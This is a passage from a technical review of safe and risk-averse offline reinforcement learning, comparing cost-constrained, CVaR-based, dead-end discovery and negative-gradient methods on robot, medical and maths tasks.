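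Two details make QPT's perfect safety record less convincing. Hu and colleagues picked the configuration with the highest reward among those that met the limit, a choice that requires running the policies. Their formula for the cost target also uses the lower of two critics' estimates, which is optimistic for cost. Xu and colleagues deliberately avoided using the lower estimate, and FOCAL uses the higher one.

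*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) extends reachability to limits above zero. Its method, BCRL, first learns the lowest future cost achievable after each action, ignoring reward. It then treats the remaining budget as part of the state and allows an action only if that lowest cost fits within the budget. For example, a robot that has used 4 of its budget of 10 may not take an action that will cost at least 7 more. An ordinary offline method then maximises reward using only the allowed actions. BCRL uses no multiplier, and one policy works for every limit.

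BCRL's average reward and cost over the three standard cost limits were 0.38 and 0.57 on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.58 and 0.67 on the Bullet tasks, and 0.69 and 0.81 on the driving tasks. A baseline sequence model had a higher reward on Safety-Gymnasium, 0.54, but its cost of 1.06 was just over the limit.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on historical ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The recorded ships had a close-encounter rate of 0.30. BCRL reduced this to 0.26 and completed 88% of its voyages. Another method had the lowest rate, 0.11, but completed no voyages, so its low rate is weak evidence of safe navigation.

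Yang and colleagues' method, LexiSafe, trains a policy first to minimise cost and then to raise reward, with a multiplier to keep it from losing what it learned in the first stage. On five speed-limit tasks, it averaged 0.79 in reward and 0.65 in cost. The strongest competitor in that comparison, from *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, averaged 0.77 and 0.14. LexiSafe's reward was 0.02 higher, but its cost was more than four times as high. Yang and colleagues consider this an improvement because, in their view, the exact cost below the limit doesn't affect whether a policy is acceptable.

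### Harm within the limit

One objection to this view is that a limit on average harm permits harm up to that limit. This is reasonable for some harms, such as a vehicle briefly exceeding a speed limit, where someone has deliberately chosen how much to tolerate. But nobody would choose to tolerate ten collisions with people per run.

Lowering the limit does not always make the policy safer. When the FISOR researchers varied the limit for several methods that constrain average cost, a smaller limit sometimes led to a higher final cost. Another option is to rank the harms. In a driving test with separate costs for crashes and speeding, Yang and colleagues trained the policy to reduce crashes first, then speeding, and only then to increase reward. The policy met both limits with this ranking and with the two costs swapped, but each limit was still above zero.

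Random outcomes make the problem harder. Suppose an action leads half the time to a state where the agent must incur at least 20 units of cost, and otherwise to a state where it can avoid any cost. The action's expected cost is 10, so a budget of 10 allows it. But after the bad outcome, every available action exceeds the budget. BCRL handles this by resetting the budget to 20 after the bad outcome and to 0 after the good one. The average cost is still 10, as BCRL's guarantee requires, but half the runs incur a cost of 20, twice the original limit.

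Reachability methods aim to rule out violations completely, yet they also average over chance. The maximum in their formula runs over the steps of a run, whereas the critic fits its targets by squared error and so learns their mean over the possible outcomes. Suppose an action causes a violation with probability p and is otherwise safe. With FOCAL's values of −1 for safe states and 25 for violations, and a discount factor close to 1, its value is about:

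$$-(1-p)+25\,p\;=\;26\,p-1$$

This is positive only if p exceeds 1/26, or about 4%. An action that causes a collision once in 1,000 uses scores −0.97 and counts as safe, even if the log records collisions at their true rate. Replacing 25 with 1,000 would lower the threshold to about 0.1%, but small errors in the critic could then make safe states look infeasible. The constant therefore sets how much risk the policy may take, much as a penalty weight does.

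## Third view: bad outcomes must count for more than their average

An action that causes a collision once in 1,000 uses has nearly the same average result as one that never does, so some researchers conclude that the average is the wrong thing to optimize.

Maximising an average makes sense when gains from good runs can offset losses from bad ones. A warehouse with 10,000 robots can budget for the few that break each month. But a patient who dies gains nothing from other patients' recoveries, and a firm bankrupted by one accident cannot make up the loss in later years. Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) argue in *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* that people making high-stakes decisions typically give bad events more weight than good ones, and that a policy trained for such decisions should do the same.

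The usual tool is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction α of cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}F_Z^{-1}(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Z is the total reward, which varies from run to run. F⁻¹(τ) is its τ-quantile, the total reward that a fraction τ of runs fall below. With α = 0.05 the formula averages the worst 5% of runs, and with α = 1 it gives the ordinary average.

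### The risky bandit

*RAMAC* (Fukazawa, Mundada and Soltani, 2026) illustrates the difference with a single-decision task, known as a *bandit*. Each action is a point on a plane. Actions on an outer ring earn a reward of about 9, but 5% of the time they also bring a penalty of 40, which leaves about −31. Actions near the centre earn about 5 and never bring a penalty.

| Actions | Average | Worst 10% | Worst 5% |
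|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−31) = 7 | about −11 | about −31 |
| Centre | 5 | about 4.5 | about 4.4 |

A policy that maximises the average chooses the ring, while maximising either of the other two columns leads to the centre. Under CVaR, the choice switches when α is about 0.5, because the ring's CVaR is roughly 9 − 2/α for any α above 0.05.

With a penalty above 80, the average would favour the centre too, so a defender of averages could argue that the penalty was too small. The advantage of CVaR is that someone who cannot say how large the penalty for a disaster should be may still be able to say what share of the worst cases matters. But the size of the penalty still matters under CVaR. If it were 3, even the ring's worst cases would earn about 6, and no choice of α would favour the centre. A separate limit on penalties would still count them.

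### Learning the range of returns

An ordinary critic gives one number per action, which is not enough to compute CVaR. A *distributional critic* takes a quantile level τ as an extra input and estimates the corresponding quantile, Z(s, a; τ). Its training target resembles the Bellman target, except that it uses a randomly chosen quantile τ′ of the next state's returns:

$$\delta=r+\gamma Z(s',a';\tau')-Z(s,a;\tau)$$

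The loss multiplies the size of the error δ by τ when the target is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. For τ = 0.05, a target below the estimate therefore counts 19 times as much as one equally far above it. The loss is smallest when about 5% of the targets lie below the estimate, which makes the estimate the 5% quantile. The method then averages the estimates for several levels τ between 0 and α and trains the policy to choose actions that raise this average.

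A distributional critic helps with one of the problems of rare harm because it can keep a few terrible outcomes separate from many harmless ones, whereas a critic that minimises squared error averages them together. It can do so only if it estimates a low enough quantile. Fukazawa and colleagues use 16 or 32 evenly spaced quantile levels, and with 32 the lowest is at about 1.6%. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 uses falls below that level, so it barely affects any of the estimates.

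### O-RAAC

Armengol Urpí and colleagues built the first fully offline method of this kind, O-RAAC (offline risk-averse actor-critic). Like BCQ, it has a generative model that proposes actions similar to those in the dataset and a second network that adjusts them slightly, but this network is trained to raise CVaR instead of the average return.

The first test, without the offline restriction, used a simulated car that had to reach a goal quickly. At each step above the speed limit, the car had a 20% chance of a penalty of 25. A policy trained to maximize average reward sped for 13 of its 24 steps. Its reward averaged 79.8 over all runs and 15.6 over the worst 10%. The risk-averse policy never sped and took 33 steps. It scored 48.0 on both measures, which was 40% lower over all runs but about three times as high over the worst 10%.

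For the offline tests, they added random penalties to the D4RL logs. The half-cheetah, for example, lost 70 with a probability of 10% at each step above a threshold speed, to represent a breakdown. The table gives results for the logs from half-trained controllers. Each cell shows the average of the worst 10% of runs, then the average of all runs:

| Robot | Recorded behaviour | Same method, maximising the average | O-RAAC | O-RAAC's objective without imitation |
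|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 9 / 344 | 66 / 341 | 214 / 331 | −55 / −52 |
| Walker | −56 / 727 | 31 / 308 | 751 / 1,282 | 55 / 92 |
| Hopper | 674 / 1,068 | 1,008 / 1,098 | 1,416 / 1,482 | 71 / 113 |

O-RAAC also had better worst-case results than the competing methods on the three expert logs. On the walker and hopper, its overall average was high too, partly because a robot that avoids falling collects reward for longer.

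The last column shows the risk of using CVaR by itself. Without the imitation part, the policy could choose actions that were not in the log, and its results collapsed. A low quantile is still an estimate, and it can be far too high for an unseen action.

On both half-cheetah logs, a version trained on the worst 25% of outcomes did better in the worst 10% of runs than the version trained on the worst 10%. The differences were modest compared with the variation between training runs, but they suggest that more extreme quantiles can be too noisy to be good training targets.

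### RAMAC

Fukazawa and colleagues object to O-RAAC's shift because it can carry a familiar action into unfamiliar territory. In the risky bandit, O-RAAC placed many actions in the gap between the ring and the centre, where the log had almost no data. Their own method, RAMAC, instead trains a single policy on two goals at once:

$$\mathcal L(\pi)=\mathcal L_{\text{clone}}(\pi)-\eta\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z(s,a))\big]$$

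The first term rewards imitating the logged actions, and η sets the weight of the second. The main version, RADAC, uses a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise and can represent several separate groups of good actions.

In the bandit, RADAC's policy at first favoured the ring. It moved to the centre as the critic learned about the penalties, and by round 950 of training most of its actions were there. The log made the penalties fairly easy to learn about, because 80% of its 10,000 recorded actions were on the ring, so about 400 of them had incurred the penalty.

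Fukazawa and colleagues also proved a bound that explains why unfamiliar actions matter so much for worst cases. If the possible scores in a state lie between m and M, then for the policy π and the behaviour policy β:

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\pi}-\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha^{\beta}\big|\;\le\;\frac{M-m}{\alpha}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\beta)$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that must move to turn one policy into the other. Moving 1% of the probability can change the average score by at most 1% of the range of scores, but it can change the average of the worst 5% of scores by up to 20% of that range.

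RADAC had the best result in the worst 10% of cases on each of six D4RL logs with added penalties. On a hopper log that mixed half-trained and expert behaviour, it scored 801, compared with 375 for O-RAAC. On the three logs with this mix, about 1% of RADAC's actions were unlike the recorded ones, compared with 6% to 29% of O-RAAC's.

RADAC did less well in a second evaluation, which used longer runs and a fixed stage of training so that nobody could pick the stage with the best results. RADAC was best on only two of the six logs. On the other four, at least one method that ignores risk and maximises the average did better in the worst 10% of runs.

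### Too few bad outcomes to learn from

The main objection to this view is that the worst cases are the hardest part of a distribution to estimate. In the earlier example, the safe action earned 1.5, while the risky action earned 2 but caused damage worth −1,000 once in 1,000 uses. The risky action's true average over the worst 5% of outcomes is −18, so CVaR should easily rule it out. With 500 recorded uses, however, the worst 5% is only 25 outcomes. The estimate is −38 if one of them includes the damage and −78 if two do. There is about a 61% chance that none do, in which case the estimate is 2, the risky action looks better than the safe one, and no risk measure can recover the missing event from the log.

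Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, found that earlier risk-sensitive methods often did poorly on highly random data. They tested two such methods, O-RAAC and CODAC, the second of which combines a distributional critic with pessimism like that of CQL. In the worst 10% of runs on a simulated HIV treatment task, where the drugs' effectiveness varied randomly, O-RAAC scored 0.5 and CODAC 26.7, while a method that maximised the average scored 52.5. Rigter and colleagues suggest that the distribution of returns may be hard to learn accurately from a fixed, highly random dataset.

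Their own method, 1R2R, does without a distributional critic. It has four steps:

1. Train several models of the environment on the log, each of which predicts the next state and reward.
2. Simulate short runs, drawing several possible next states from the models at each step.
3. Continue each run from one of the worst of these states, as judged by the current value estimates.
4. Train an ordinary critic and policy on the simulated runs together with the log.

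Where data are thin, the models disagree, so the possible next states are widely spread and the worst of them are very bad. Where outcomes are truly random, the same thing happens even if the models agree. The method therefore avoids unseen actions and risky ones by the same mechanism. If the values of the next states follow a bell curve, the deduction for α = 0.1 is:

$$1.75\,\sqrt{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_A^2}$$

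σ_E is the spread in value due to disagreement between the models, and σ_A is the spread due to chance. If σ_E is 4 and σ_A is 3, the deduction is 1.75 × 5, or about 8.8.

1R2R scored 53.9 on the HIV task, only slightly more than the 52.5 scored by the method that ignored risk. It beat O-RAAC on all 12 logs of hopping and walking robots disturbed by random forces, and CODAC on nine of them. But on the walker logs that mixed half-trained and expert behaviour, methods that maximise the average did much better than 1R2R, in one case scoring 60 to its 11. Rigter and colleagues also tuned the settings by running policies in the simulator, which an offline user cannot do.

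On a task of exchanging currency before a deadline, CODAC scored 67.6 in its worst 10% of runs, higher than any other method tested, and averaged 74.0 overall. One method that ignored risk averaged 100.4 but scored 27.0 in its worst 10% of runs.

The harms in the tests of O-RAAC and RAMAC were also not very rare, since each risky step had a 5% to 20% chance of a penalty. The tests show that these methods can respond to harm that appears many times in the log, which is useful but much easier than responding to one or two accidents.

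### Worst steps and worst runs

Another difficulty is that adding up the worst 10% of outcomes at each step can overstate the loss in the worst 10% of runs. Suppose a run has two steps, each with an independent 10% chance of losing 10. The worst 10% at each step total −20. But only 1% of runs lose 20, and another 18% lose 10, so the worst 10% of runs average −11. Methods such as 1R2R that apply CVaR at every step can therefore be far more cautious than α suggests.

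O-RAAC avoids this doubling, but in each state it considers the worst 10% of possible future outcomes, regardless of what has happened so far. Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, point out that this need not improve the worst 10% of whole runs either, because whether a further loss puts a run among the worst depends on how much reward it has already collected.

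*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) explains that the CVaR of a whole run has no ordinary Bellman update. The classical solution adds a continuous variable to the state. Moghimi and Ku add the reward collected so far and the accumulated discount to the state, so the policy can become more or less cautious during a run. On a simulated trading task, their policies learned more from a log of random trades than O-RAAC and CODAC did. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that distributional critics are less accurate offline.

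CVaR also ignores everything outside the worst fraction of outcomes, so it scores two actions the same if their worst outcomes are equally bad, even when their good outcomes differ greatly. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) reports that CVaR can become overly conservative. On one maze task, replacing the average with CVaR raised the success rate from 38% to 54%, but a smoother reweighting of all outcomes did better.

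### Learning what to avoid

Good results can also hide bad ones because both enter the same estimate. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) separate the two and use the recorded data to find treatments to avoid, rather than the best treatment. They look for *dead ends*, states from which a bad final outcome follows whatever anyone does. Infeasible states are the equivalent for safety limits.

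Their method, dead-end discovery, learns two value functions from the same records:

- **Q_D** has a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 at every other step.
- **Q_R** has a reward of +1 when a patient recovers and 0 at every other step.

Neither value function uses a discount, so the values can be read as probabilities. If the estimates are exact, −Q_D(s, a) is the probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best available treatment is chosen at every later step. A state is a dead end exactly when Q_D is −1 for every treatment.

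The *security condition* then limits how often a policy π may choose each treatment:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\le\;1+Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death in 80% of cases even with the best later care, then Q_D = −0.8 and the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. If death is certain, the limit is zero. In a dead end, every treatment has a limit of zero, so no policy can satisfy the condition, and the condition is useful only before a patient reaches that state.

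Rejecting a dangerous treatment requires less information than finding the best one. A treatment can be rejected using only evidence of what happens after it, but showing that it is the best of 25 also requires evidence about the other 24. If doctors have used only four of the treatments on patients in some state, the data may show that two of them are dangerous without showing what the patient should receive instead.

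The saving is only partial, because Q_D assumes the best care afterwards and so depends on estimates for later treatments, including rarely used ones. Q_D also has only negative rewards, so an untried treatment whose estimate stayed at 0 would seem to carry no risk. In Q_R, an estimate of 0 would have the opposite error, making the treatment seem to offer no chance of recovery. Q_R serves as a check when the estimates are imperfect, though it would be redundant if they were exact, because it would equal 1 + Q_D.

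### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection; 17,730 survived and 1,881 died. The records contained 44 measurements, grouped into four-hour steps. The 25 treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. To make sure the method trained on deaths regularly, every batch of 64 transitions included two that were the last before a death.

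A red flag meant that Q_D was at most −0.25 and Q_R at most 0.75. The threshold for a red flag was therefore an estimated 25% risk of death, far below the certainty that defines a dead end. A yellow flag gave an earlier warning, at −0.15 and 0.85. A state's values were the medians across all 25 treatments, since the highest value could easily come from a treatment with little data.

They tested the flags on 2,942 patients held out of training. Among patients who died, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of those who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

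At 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7% of the patients who died as having reached a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. If these rates applied to every test patient, the method would flag about eight people who died and about five who survived. False alarms make up a large share of the flags despite the low false-positive rate because survivors outnumber deaths by more than nine to one.

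The researchers also examined 151 patients with enough data before and after their first flag. Value estimates began to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, and the treatments patients received had lower estimated values than several alternatives.

### Adding the range of outcomes

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) combined dead-end discovery with a distributional critic. They replaced Q_D in the security condition with the CVaR of its returns, and added CQL's pessimism about treatments with little data. They used records of 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom died.

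The new version gave warnings about 10 hours earlier on average. This alone is not strong evidence, because CVaR is never higher than the average and so tends to cross a threshold sooner. The warnings also came earlier for survivors. A better comparison uses every possible threshold. The area under the resulting curve rose from 0.66 to 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of deaths from survivals.

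The improvement probably came from better-trained estimates rather than from CVaR itself. Adding either CQL's pessimism or the distributional critic alone to the original method raised the area to 0.77. When the only outcomes are death and survival, the exact CVaR is the risk of death divided by α, capped at 1. With α = 0.1, a risk of 5% becomes 0.5, and any risk above 10% becomes 1. Using CVaR makes the method more cautious, but the exact CVaR cannot rank patients any better than the risk itself.

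### Warnings and causes

A warning that preceded a death does not prove that a different treatment would have saved the patient. Doctors give more vasopressors to patients who are getting worse, so high doses would often precede death even if they did no harm. In the 2021 study, the use of both treatments rose sharply as the value estimates fell. The treatments may have contributed to the decline, or the doctors may have been responding to it.

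Fatemi and colleagues argue against the second explanation because patients who died and patients who survived had similar severity scores and value estimates before the first flag. But the two groups could still have differed in ways these measures do not capture, such as earlier illnesses, which the researchers list as a possible addition to their data.

Some dead ends may also reflect decisions to stop treatment. The study counted a record as a death even when it ended because staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop. If doctors usually withdraw care in some state, nearly everyone in that state dies, and the method will label it a dead end whether or not further treatment could have helped.

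Killian and colleagues state that they make no causal claims about treatments. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, describe a severe problem across this field in evaluating both treatments during learning and the final policy. To distinguish harmful treatments from those given to the sickest patients, researchers would need a trial, or records detailed enough to show why doctors chose each dose.

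## Fourth view: the policy must be pushed away from recorded failures

A cost critic or a risk-averse critic changes how a method rates a harmful action, but many methods then train the policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher ratings. This training can give a recorded crash little weight, but it still treats the crash as an example to copy. Some researchers therefore want training to lower the probability of recorded failures directly.

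Most of the evidence comes from language models, where wrong answers are plentiful and easy to check. The main difficulty is that pushing a policy away from a fixed set of failures has no natural stopping point.

### Copying with weights that are always positive

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, proposed the standard form of weighted copying. It trains the policy to maximise:

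$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

A(s, a) is the advantage of the recorded action, and β sets how strongly the weights favour better actions. IQL and the robot policy of Wang and colleagues use versions of this rule.

The exponential comes from a limit on how far the policy may move from the data. Peng and colleagues look for the policy with the highest expected advantage that stays within a fixed distance of the behaviour policy μ. The solution is:

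$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(\beta A(s,a)\big)$$

A tighter limit on the distance gives a smaller β. Each recorded probability is multiplied by a positive number, so a bad action can become rare, but its probability never reaches zero.

Suppose half the recorded actions have an advantage of −1 and half have +1. With β = 1, each failure gets a weight of about 0.37 and each success about 2.72, so failures make up about 12% of the total weight. Raising β to 3 cuts their share to about 0.25%, but it also magnifies the critic's errors. With β = 3, an action whose advantage the critic overestimates by 1 gets about 20 times the weight it should. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because very large ones can destabilise training.

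Weighted copying helps least where the log contains only failures. Suppose every recorded robot at one position near a shelf drove on and crashed. The reference value of that state and the value of driving on are then both about −10, so the action's advantage is about 0 and its weight is 1. The policy copies driving on at full weight, because the advantage compares an action only with its recorded alternatives.

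Giving failures a weight of zero keeps the policy from copying them, but it also discards the information they contain. On hard problems, there may be few successes left to learn from.

### Why the push never fades

A *negative gradient* is a training update that lowers the probability of a recorded bad action or response. The simplest algorithm that produces one is REINFORCE, which updates the policy in the direction:

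$$R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Here y is a language model's response to a question. The model writes the response in pieces called tokens, but the algorithm treats the whole response as one action with one reward. If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the update makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely.

REINFORCE is designed for training data that the policy generates itself. As a wrong response becomes unlikely, the policy rarely produces it, so few updates push against it. In a fixed dataset, the response appears just as often as before, so updates keep pushing against it. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) identify this as the reason REINFORCE fails on recorded data.

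Suppose a wrong response makes up half the recorded answers to a question. A language model gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities. The expected push on the response's score is the frequency with which it appears in training, multiplied by 1 − π, where π is its current probability:

| Current probability | Push on the policy's own data | Push on the fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
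| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.4995 |

On the fixed dataset, the push away from a failed response grows as the policy becomes less likely to produce it. The objective depends on the logarithm of the response's probability, so it has no floor. Cutting the probability from 1% to 0.1% improves the objective as much as cutting it from 10% to 1%. Training can therefore keep lowering the objective indefinitely, and Le Roux and colleagues warn that the model's outputs eventually degenerate.

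Continuous actions can make this worse. If a policy draws a robot's speed from a bell curve of fixed width, the push away from a recorded bad speed is proportional to the distance between that speed and the centre of the curve. The push therefore gets stronger as the policy moves away, and may drive the speed to the edge of the permitted range.

The update also does not determine which action should replace the failure. If the log for some state contains only crashes from driving straight, lowering that action's probability raises the probability of all other actions, including a full-speed swerve that nobody has tried. Negative gradients can therefore push the policy toward unseen actions even when no critic overrates them.

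### Attraction, repulsion and the baseline

Implementations of REINFORCE usually subtract a number c, the *baseline*, from every reward. When the policy learns from its own data, the baseline reduces noise without changing the expected update, but on recorded data it changes what the policy learns.

To show why, Le Roux and colleagues split the objective into successes, with R ≥ 0, and failures, with R < 0:

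$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(R-c)\log\pi\big]=\sum_{\text{successes}}\mu R\log\pi\;-\sum_{\text{failures}}\mu|R|\log\pi\;-\;c\sum_{\text{all}}\mu\log\pi$$

Each sum compares the policy with some fixed distribution of responses. The usual measure of such a mismatch is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. KL(p‖π) is zero when π matches p and grows without limit as π approaches zero for something that p produces. For any fixed p, the sum of p log π equals −KL(p‖π) plus a constant. Substituting this into each part and reversing the sign gives the loss that training minimises:

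$$\mathcal L(\pi)=\text{constant}+R^+\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^+\|\pi)-R^-\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu^-\|\pi)-c\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\pi)$$

The distributions μ⁺ and μ⁻ contain the recorded successes and failures, weighted by the size of their rewards, and R⁺ and R⁻ are the total weights. The R⁺ term pulls the policy towards the successes, and the R⁻ term pushes it away from the failures without limit. The baseline pulls the policy towards the whole dataset when c is negative and pushes it away when c is positive.

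A negative baseline can therefore stabilise training, but it does so by reducing the weight on failures. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a baseline of −0.5, successes get a weight of 1.5 and failures −0.5, so the policy is still pushed away from failures without limit. With a baseline of −1, the weights are 2 and 0, and training is certain to be stable, but only because it ignores the failures. Le Roux and colleagues argue that stopping early and penalising distance from the data have a similar drawback, since both work by partly or fully ignoring the failures.

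### Scaling each failure by its current probability

Their own method, TOPR (tapered off-policy REINFORCE), weakens the push from a failure as the policy abandons it:

$$\sum_{\text{successes}}\mu(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;+\sum_{\text{failures}}\mu(y)\,\min\!\Big\{\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\Big\}\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Successes keep their ordinary weight. The weight of each failure is multiplied by the ratio of its current probability to its recorded probability, capped at 1. If the recorded probability is 0.5 and the current probability is 0.001, the ratio is 0.002, and the failure's weight drops from 0.5 to 0.001. In the example with the wrong response, this makes the push fade again, as it would if the policy were trained on its own data.

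The ratio must be able to reach zero. Le Roux and colleagues prove that if every failure kept some minimum weight, however small, the objective would again be unbounded.

The cap matters because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the current policy makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely than the recorded policy did, the ratio is about 17,000, and without the cap a single failure could overwhelm the rest of the data. Successes are not weighted by the ratio, because a ratio near zero would stop the policy from relearning a good response that had become unlikely.

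PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a better-known method, controls the push differently. It stops updating on a response once its probability has changed by a set fraction, usually 20%. A failed response that starts with a probability of 0.5 therefore gets no further push once its probability falls below 0.4.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains on pairs of one good and one bad response, and raises the probability of the good one relative to the bad one. Its loss can improve even if both probabilities fall. If the good response drops from 10% to 5% and the bad one from 10% to 1%, the good response becomes five times as likely as the bad one, but 14 percentage points have gone to other responses that may be worse than either.

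### Results on maths problems

Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and high-school competition problems from MATH. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model write 16 solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems and 32 to each of 7,500 MATH problems. They then trained the model on these solutions in a single pass, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

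On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first but then collapsed, and by the end most of its solutions did not state an answer in the required form. PPO made little progress because most responses soon passed its limit. DPO did better than both but much worse than TOPR.

Discarding the failures gave stable training but substantially lower accuracy than TOPR. TOPR's advantage came mainly from problems that the model had solved rarely or never. On MATH, the model trained with TOPR solved almost twice as many problems on its first attempt as the original model did.

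TOPR was also most accurate when successes made up 10% to 20% of the effective weight and failures made up the rest. This held whether Le Roux and colleagues changed the mix of data or adjusted the baseline. In a further GSM8K test with several rounds of training, they kept only one correct solution per problem and filled the rest of the dataset with wrong ones. Accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for a random selection. This method helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct solutions were scarce.

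The cap mattered less than the theory might suggest, since uncapped ratios worked as well as TOPR with the default settings. But when Le Roux and colleagues raised the share of failures to 60% and loosened a separate limit on the size of updates, TOPR still improved the model, while uncapped ratios made it worse, increasing bad solutions from 12% to 31%.

The model generated all the data in these experiments at the start of each round, so the policy began as the behaviour policy, whose probabilities were recorded. Le Roux and colleagues expect numerical difficulties with data from another source. A hospital log also does not record how likely each physician was to choose a treatment, so researchers would have to estimate this probability before computing the ratio.

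### Favouring successes instead

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, give nearly the opposite advice about weights. They argue that a policy has less to learn from another policy's failures, since it may be unlikely to make the same mistakes. Their method, AsymRE, uses no ratio, only a baseline set slightly below the average recorded reward so that successes count for more than failures.

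They work out which policy this produces if it can set the probability of every response independently. Let V be the baseline and V^μ the average recorded reward. If V is below V^μ, training converges to:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\max\{0,\;\mu(y)\,(r(y)-V)-\tau\}}{V^\mu-V}$$

The number τ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take a question with three recorded responses, one wrong with a reward of 0 and two correct with a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.5:

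| Baseline | Wrong (50% of the log) | Correct, common (30%) | Correct, less common (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 45% | 30% |
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Raising the baseline from −0.5 to 0 removes the wrong response. Raising it further only removes the less common correct response. Once the baseline reaches the average reward, the policy generally keeps a single response, which may be a common mediocre one rather than a rare excellent one.

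Arnal and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated choice among 100 options, where the average recorded reward was about 0.54. The policy kept many options when the baseline was just below that average, but only one when the baseline was at or above it. Further rounds of training could not recover the others.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, replacing the recorded responses with new ones every 250 steps. All seven training runs collapsed when the baseline equaled the average reward, but all seven were stable when it was 0.1 lower (rewards were +1 or −1). Training with even lower baselines was also stable but tended to be slower.

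A baseline at the average reward makes the positive and negative weights for each question cancel, but this balance fails on old data. *ASymPO* (2026) offers one explanation, which is that a response's contribution to the loss also depends on how unlikely the response is under the current policy. If a success and a failure have weights of +1 and −1, but their average negative log-probabilities per token are 0.5 and 2, the failure contributes four times as much as the success.

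Even slightly old data can make training unstable. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio*, Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) delayed the use of each batch of responses by two steps. Two common methods, GRPO and GSPO, then earned much lower rewards that fluctuated severely. A third, CISPO, collapsed even without the delay. Their remedy reduces the weight of a token if the current policy would have been unlikely to write the text before it. Like TOPR, this weakens updates from responses that the policy has become unlikely to produce, but it applies to successes as well as failures.

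The two sets of advice about weights conflict less than they seem to, because TOPR's push away from each failure fades and AsymRE's does not. TOPR can therefore give failures a large weight, while AsymRE has to keep its pushes small from the start. Wrong answers were common in all these experiments, so nobody has shown that either weighting works for logs in which failures are rare.

### The lower baseline as pessimism

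Lowering the baseline by δ has a simple effect on the training objective. If r̄ is the average reward, then:

$$\big(r-(\bar r-\delta)\big)\log\pi=(r-\bar r)\log\pi+\delta\log\pi$$

The extra term, δ log π, is plain behaviour cloning of every recorded response, good or bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise interprets AsymRE as REINFORCE plus imitation of an older policy. In Le Roux and colleagues' decomposition, the extra term is the pull towards the whole dataset that a negative c produces.

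*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) connects this imitation to pessimism. It proves that, under certain conditions, training with a lowered baseline is equivalent to a game against an opponent. The opponent chooses the reward function that makes the policy look worst compared with the recorded behaviour, but is penalised for disagreeing with the recorded rewards. The policy then does as well as it can against that choice. An optimistic guess about a response far from the data doesn't help the policy, because the opponent can assign that response a low reward with little penalty.

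Lowering the baseline reduces how much the data must cover. When the baseline is the average, the guarantee of Cao and colleagues requires the data to cover every policy that training might consider. The lowered baseline guarantees that the learned policy does nearly as well as any single policy that the data cover well. The same kind of guarantee supports pessimism in the first view.

In the theory, δ also shrinks as one over the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions cut it to a tenth. PEVI's deduction for uncertainty shrinks at the same rate with its number of records.

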